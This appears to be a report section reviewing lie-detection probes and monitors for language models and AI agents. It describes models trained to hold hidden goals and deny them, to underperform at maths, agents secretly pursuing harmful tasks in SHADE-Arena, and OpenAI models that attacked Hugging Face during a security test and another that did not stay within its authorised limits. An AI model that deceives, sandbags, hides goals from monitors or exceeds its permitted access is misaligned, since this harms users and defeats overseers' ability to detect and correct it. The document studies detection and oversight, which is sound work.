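*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results so far. In October 2026 the researchers' organisation, FAR.AI, released 163,016 conversations for training probes. Half of the conversations contain a falsehood, and in most of those, something earlier in the conversation contradicts the false statement, so the researchers can label it without guessing what the model believes. Some of their probes combine information from several layers and many words instead of using a single point.

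The researchers tested the probes on agents carrying out computer tasks. Some of the agents were also secretly pursuing a harmful task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In SHADE-Arena, the office tasks that human reviewers had found difficult, the best probes scored 0.987 on the index where guessing scores 0.5. The best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977.

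The gap was larger when the cut-off was strict enough to keep the false alarm rate at 1%. At that rate, the best probe on one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, an AI system that monitored the agent's actions.

The 1% false-alarm rate may not hold in practice, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each cut-off on the same material they used for scoring, whereas a company would have to choose it before seeing new data. The rate is also per step, so if false alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that figure, but Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that they may still be a challenge in practice.

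These probes also had to recognise a breach that was already under way. A test of hidden goals comes closer to a forecast, because researchers question the model before it acts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards an invented company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With customers on the free tier, the model behaved normally. When the context indicated a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a 2% false alarm rate. On the free tier, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal, no more than it flagged honest answers.

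The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may in some sense not "believe" it has the goal. Lenders face a similar difficulty with a borrower who sincerely means to repay and later changes his mind. If a model becomes dishonest only in certain circumstances, even an accurate probe will detect no dishonesty when a developer questions the model in other circumstances.

The index was above 0.90 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, including the Bird Labs one, but just over 0.80 for two and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths. A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as answers to a question about its honesty, did as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908.

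Four months earlier, Cooney and colleagues had found probes far less useful on seven of these models. They tested two probes and a method based on the probabilities of a model's answers. The median balanced accuracy of these detectors was between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 when models had learned the lie in training.

One of the probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly well, scoring 0.75 on the ranking index, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. It could still partly separate the two, but its cut-off, which the researchers had set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an influential earlier result, in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected how the code set the cut-off, the probe caught 73.2%.

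The newer probes had much more varied training, which may explain why they did better. But in their tests of hidden goals, both teams kept only lies that the model had revealed in its written reasoning, so neither result shows how a probe would perform on a model that never writes down what it is hiding.

### Whether the examples are real deception

All these scores depend on examples that researchers know to be deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not have the right ones. The paper focuses on the danger of strategic deception, in which a system deliberately causes a false belief in order to achieve something.

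Much deceptive behaviour is simpler than strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what she wants her opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector that works on such reflexes might miss strategic deception, because nobody knows whether the two have anything in common inside the model.

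Role-play causes a similar confusion. Models rarely deceive people spontaneously in experiments, so researchers often write a story that calls for a deceiver. The model may then be playing the part it was given rather than trying to deceive anyone. The dishonest agents in Hollinsworth's tests were instructed to pursue their hidden task, so their success doesn't rule out role-play. A prompt may even change what the model represents as true, and a false statement that matches that representation would not be a lie.

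Studies that assign lies to human volunteers have much the same flaw, but psychologists can safely assume that a volunteer knows which story is false. Researchers testing a model have to establish this as well.

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to avoid the dispute about intentions by looking only for statements that a model has reason to believe are false. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and found it helpful but insufficient. The approach also misses betrayal through silence or through true but misleading statements, both of which Diplomacy players use easily.

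Researchers can also test probes on falsehoods that nobody asked the model to tell. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and probes separated these from truthful answers with a score of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model tested. The task was made easier by using only answers that another AI system had rated as clearly truthful or extremely deceptive. The models may also be repeating a trained response, so this result does more to address the worry about role-play than the worry about reflexes.

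Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence that models hold beliefs. If a model really assumes that the user is a woman, the assumption should affect tasks that were not in its training. In their best model of this kind, it did so 78% of the time. But they acknowledge that this approach is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can confirm only the lying models they can catch, and a detector's score on those models may be a poor guide to how well it detects others.

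Real incidents might supply better examples, but they aren't labelled. AISI has the full record of an agent that deceived strangers without being instructed to, but still cannot tell how much the agent believed the situation was real.

### A breach found late and a warning heeded

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until 20 July, a week after it ended. The models were taking part in a security test at the time of the attack, so the test itself created the opportunity for harm.

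An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) noted that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. The evidence had therefore existed in writing, but investigators used it only after the breach. OpenAI says it is now investing in monitors that read reasoning as the model produces it. These monitors might find such evidence in time to warn of a breach, provided that newer models continue to write down their reasoning.

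Breaches can also improve later forecasts. OpenAI says it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is the company's own account, but tests drawn from real failures plausibly predict behaviour better than invented ones.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, the developer acted on a warning before the public had to rely on the system. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

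Nobody can say whether the warning was correct, for the same reason that a lender never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. There is still reason to take a failed test more seriously than a passed one. A model trying to look trustworthy will pass whenever it recognises the test, so a failure usually means it didn't recognise the test or misbehaved anyway. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it treats the situation as a game.

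One late discovery and one cancelled release are not enough to calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. To measure those rates, developers would have to publish a forecast for every model they release and then report how the model behaved, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. Until then, a developer can still act sensibly on an uncertain warning. If a breach would do 20 times as much harm as a delay, and the delay would prevent it, holding the model back is the better choice whenever the chance of a breach is above 5%.
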